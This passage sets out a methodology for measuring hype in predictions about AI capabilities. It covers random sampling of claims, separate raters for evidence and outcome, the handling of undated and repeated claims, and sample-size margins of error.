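A better study would start from a defined pool of claims, such as all predictions about what AI will be able to do, including those by critics, from several years of company announcements, investor calls, research abstracts and newspaper columns. The analyst would then draw claims at random before looking up any outcomes. One group of raters would judge how well the evidence supported each claim when it was made, and a separate group would judge whether it came true.

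Undated claims should stay in the sample as a separate category. Nobody can score them, but dropping them would remove the vaguest claims and make speakers look more careful than they are.

Repeated claims are harder to handle. If 500 newspapers report one remark by Musk, a study of how often speakers exaggerate should count it once, but a study of how much exaggeration the public hears should give it far more weight than a remark that nobody reported. The two studies could both be correct and still reach very different results from the same statements.

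The sample also has to be large enough. If 40% of all claims were hype, a random sample of 200 would usually give a figure within about seven percentage points of that, but with a sample of five the margin would be roughly 43 points. Even a sample of 200 would be less informative if all the claims came from 2022, because many of their outcomes would depend on the same surge in language models. The analyst should therefore include claims from several years and about different kinds of AI, such as chatbots, robots and medical software.
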